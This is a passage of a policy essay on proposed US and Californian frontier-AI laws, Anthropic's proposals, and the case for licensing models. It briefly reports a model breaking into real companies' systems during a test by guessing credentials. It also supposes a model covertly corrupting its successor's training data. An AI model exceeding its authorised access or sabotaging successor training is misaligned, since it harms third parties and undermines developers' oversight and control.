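The outcome also matters for other companies. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that a Google Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. Google said the model had guessed credentials it believed were within the evaluation's scope.

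### Proposals in Congress and California

By early December 2026, Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI but had passed none. Hashim, Irwin and Ford explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

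The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. It sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organisations to check companies' work. In the original version of July 2026, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development as well as its deployment. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), a company could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to court. Congress would also receive a copy of every order.

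The July version also set penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. OpenAI took in about $74 million a day in the second quarter, so it could in theory keep running a blocked model and pay about a seventh of its revenue in penalties. Wilful violations would also be crimes, which would probably worry executives more. A separate "kill switch" bill would set penalties of up to $20 million a day for ignoring an emergency shutdown order, according to *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*, from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

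Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would require companies to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Like FRONTIER, it would use independent organisations for testing. The licence requirement would block the release of a dangerous product, but a company could still use an unlicensed model for its own research.

The SAFE AI Act, so far a discussion draft, would go further by placing government evaluators inside companies to test models before either internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. The regulator could also make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the regulator ban fully automated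 AI research.

Rep. Sara Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Its main weakness is that most measures other than the emergency power, which would start almost immediately, would take 18 months to begin. If the leading companies keep improving their models at twice the old pace, as METR estimates for Anthropic, they would by then have made as much progress as once took three years.

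SB 27, a Californian bill introduced on 7 December, would take effect much sooner, on 1 April 2027. It would cap the share of computing power that the largest developers can use for frontier research and development. It would also stop them from using a new model to automate that research until a set period after the model's weights last changed. They could still train, test and sell the model, or use it for safety and security. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) are enthusiastic about the bill in *Analyzing SB 27*, though they advised one of its co-sponsors. Mowshowitz (2026) also supports it in *RTFB*, and says he would not have done so a year earlier.

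| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | Main kind of rule | Does it reach internal deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Disclosure | Yes, through the framework and summaries sent to the state |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | Disclosure | Yes, much as in California |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | In force, with fines since August | Assessment | Disputed |
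| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Assessment, with an emergency power | In the July version, through orders to suspend development |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Assessment, with binding standards and a power to block | Yes, tests come first |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Permission | Approval is for release |
| California's SB 27 | Proposed | A fixed limit, closest to permission | Yes, for AI research |

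### What Anthropic has asked for

Anthropic's requests have become more demanding. In October 2026, Politico obtained a draft bill that the company had been showing to lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators, whom the companies could pay, would have 72 hours to report such a risk to the Commerce Department.

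*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. The word "imminent" is a particular problem for self-improving systems. If a model quietly corrupted its successor's training data, the harm might come a year later, and officials would struggle to call it imminent while they could still prevent it. Anthropic said the draft represented policies it had been advocating since June.

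Six weeks later, Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law. Companies would have to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also include his speed limit on self-improvement and measures to slow development at the frontier. The duties to assess and test resemble existing European ones, while embedded evaluators and the speed limit would cover models that a company never releases. Amodei still opposes stopping AI development altogether, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

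Amodei has also compared the regulation of frontier AI to aircraft certification, which helps show what a permission rule could look like. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration must approve a new airliner's design before it can carry passengers. The manufacturer also needs the agency's permission for earlier test flights, so the rules cover aviation's equivalent of internal testing.

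Certifying a new type of aircraft often takes five to nine years, and the design changes little afterwards, whereas a frontier model may be out of date within months. Certification also depends on the regulator's independence. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

### Should companies need a licence?

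OpenAI supported licensing for powerful models in 2023. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how the political mood then changed and regulation converged on published safety frameworks instead. The MONITOR Act has brought licensing back.

The best argument for a licence is that the company can't cancel it. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause when keeping it might have meant falling behind, and no outsider could stop the company from doing so. A licence would also apply to a company's American competitors, so a careful company would lose less by waiting. This would work even if officials were no wiser than the company's executives, as long as they were less eager to see the model on sale.

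Critics worry that a government could use a licence to punish a company it dislikes or reward one that flatters it. That risk exists even without a licensing law. In June 2026, the US government sent Anthropic a letter that forced it to disable two models. According to the company, the letter gave no details of the problem. Hashim and colleagues say that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. A law with published standards, written reasons and quick access to a court could therefore make it harder for officials to abuse their power.

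The July version of FRONTIER tried to do this by making its procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still try to act on other grounds. The AI Futures Project considers its proposed limit on risk the best approach if a government runs it well, but concedes that a hostile government could abuse it more easily than a rule about computing power. For example, a government could not easily single out one company with a rule requiring every company to devote at least 70% of its computing power to serving outside customers. However, such a rule would apply whether a company's models were safe or dangerous.

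Officials may also be too slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to greet another tree. A slow review delays useful models as well as dangerous ones.

Much of the delay would depend on staffing. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports the size of the EU's evaluation unit shortly before its powers began. Suppose a regulator of that size has six teams of six, and each review takes a team eight weeks. It could complete about 39 reviews a year, which would be enough if five companies each released four models a year. If each company needed approval for one internal checkpoint a month, the regulator would receive 60 cases a year and its backlog would grow by 21 a year.

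The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that requiring federal tests before release would be effective only if CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, has the people and tools to keep up. Because there are only about five frontier companies, the institute thinks government testing could be faster and more independent than building a new industry of private assessors.

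Lawmakers also have to decide what happens if the regulator misses its deadline. If the company may then release the model, an overloaded regulator ends up approving models without checking them. If the company must keep waiting, officials can block a model by doing nothing, which makes political abuse easier. It might be better to let the company go to court after the deadline while the model stays on hold. The hold would matter most for published weights, which nobody can recall. A shorter default hold might be reasonable for a hosted model with a few hundred customers.

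Foreign competition is a stronger objection to licensing the internal use of AI models than to licensing their sale. A Chinese company would need an American sales licence to serve American customers, but it could use its own model for research in China without one. A licence for internal use would therefore slow American companies without directly slowing their Chinese competitors. Even a sales licence would leave a gap, because a foreign company could publish a model's weights online and Americans could download them. Closing that gap would take an agreement between governments. Amodei wants the United States to seek one with China while keeping its limits on chip exports, and the White House has so far taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents.
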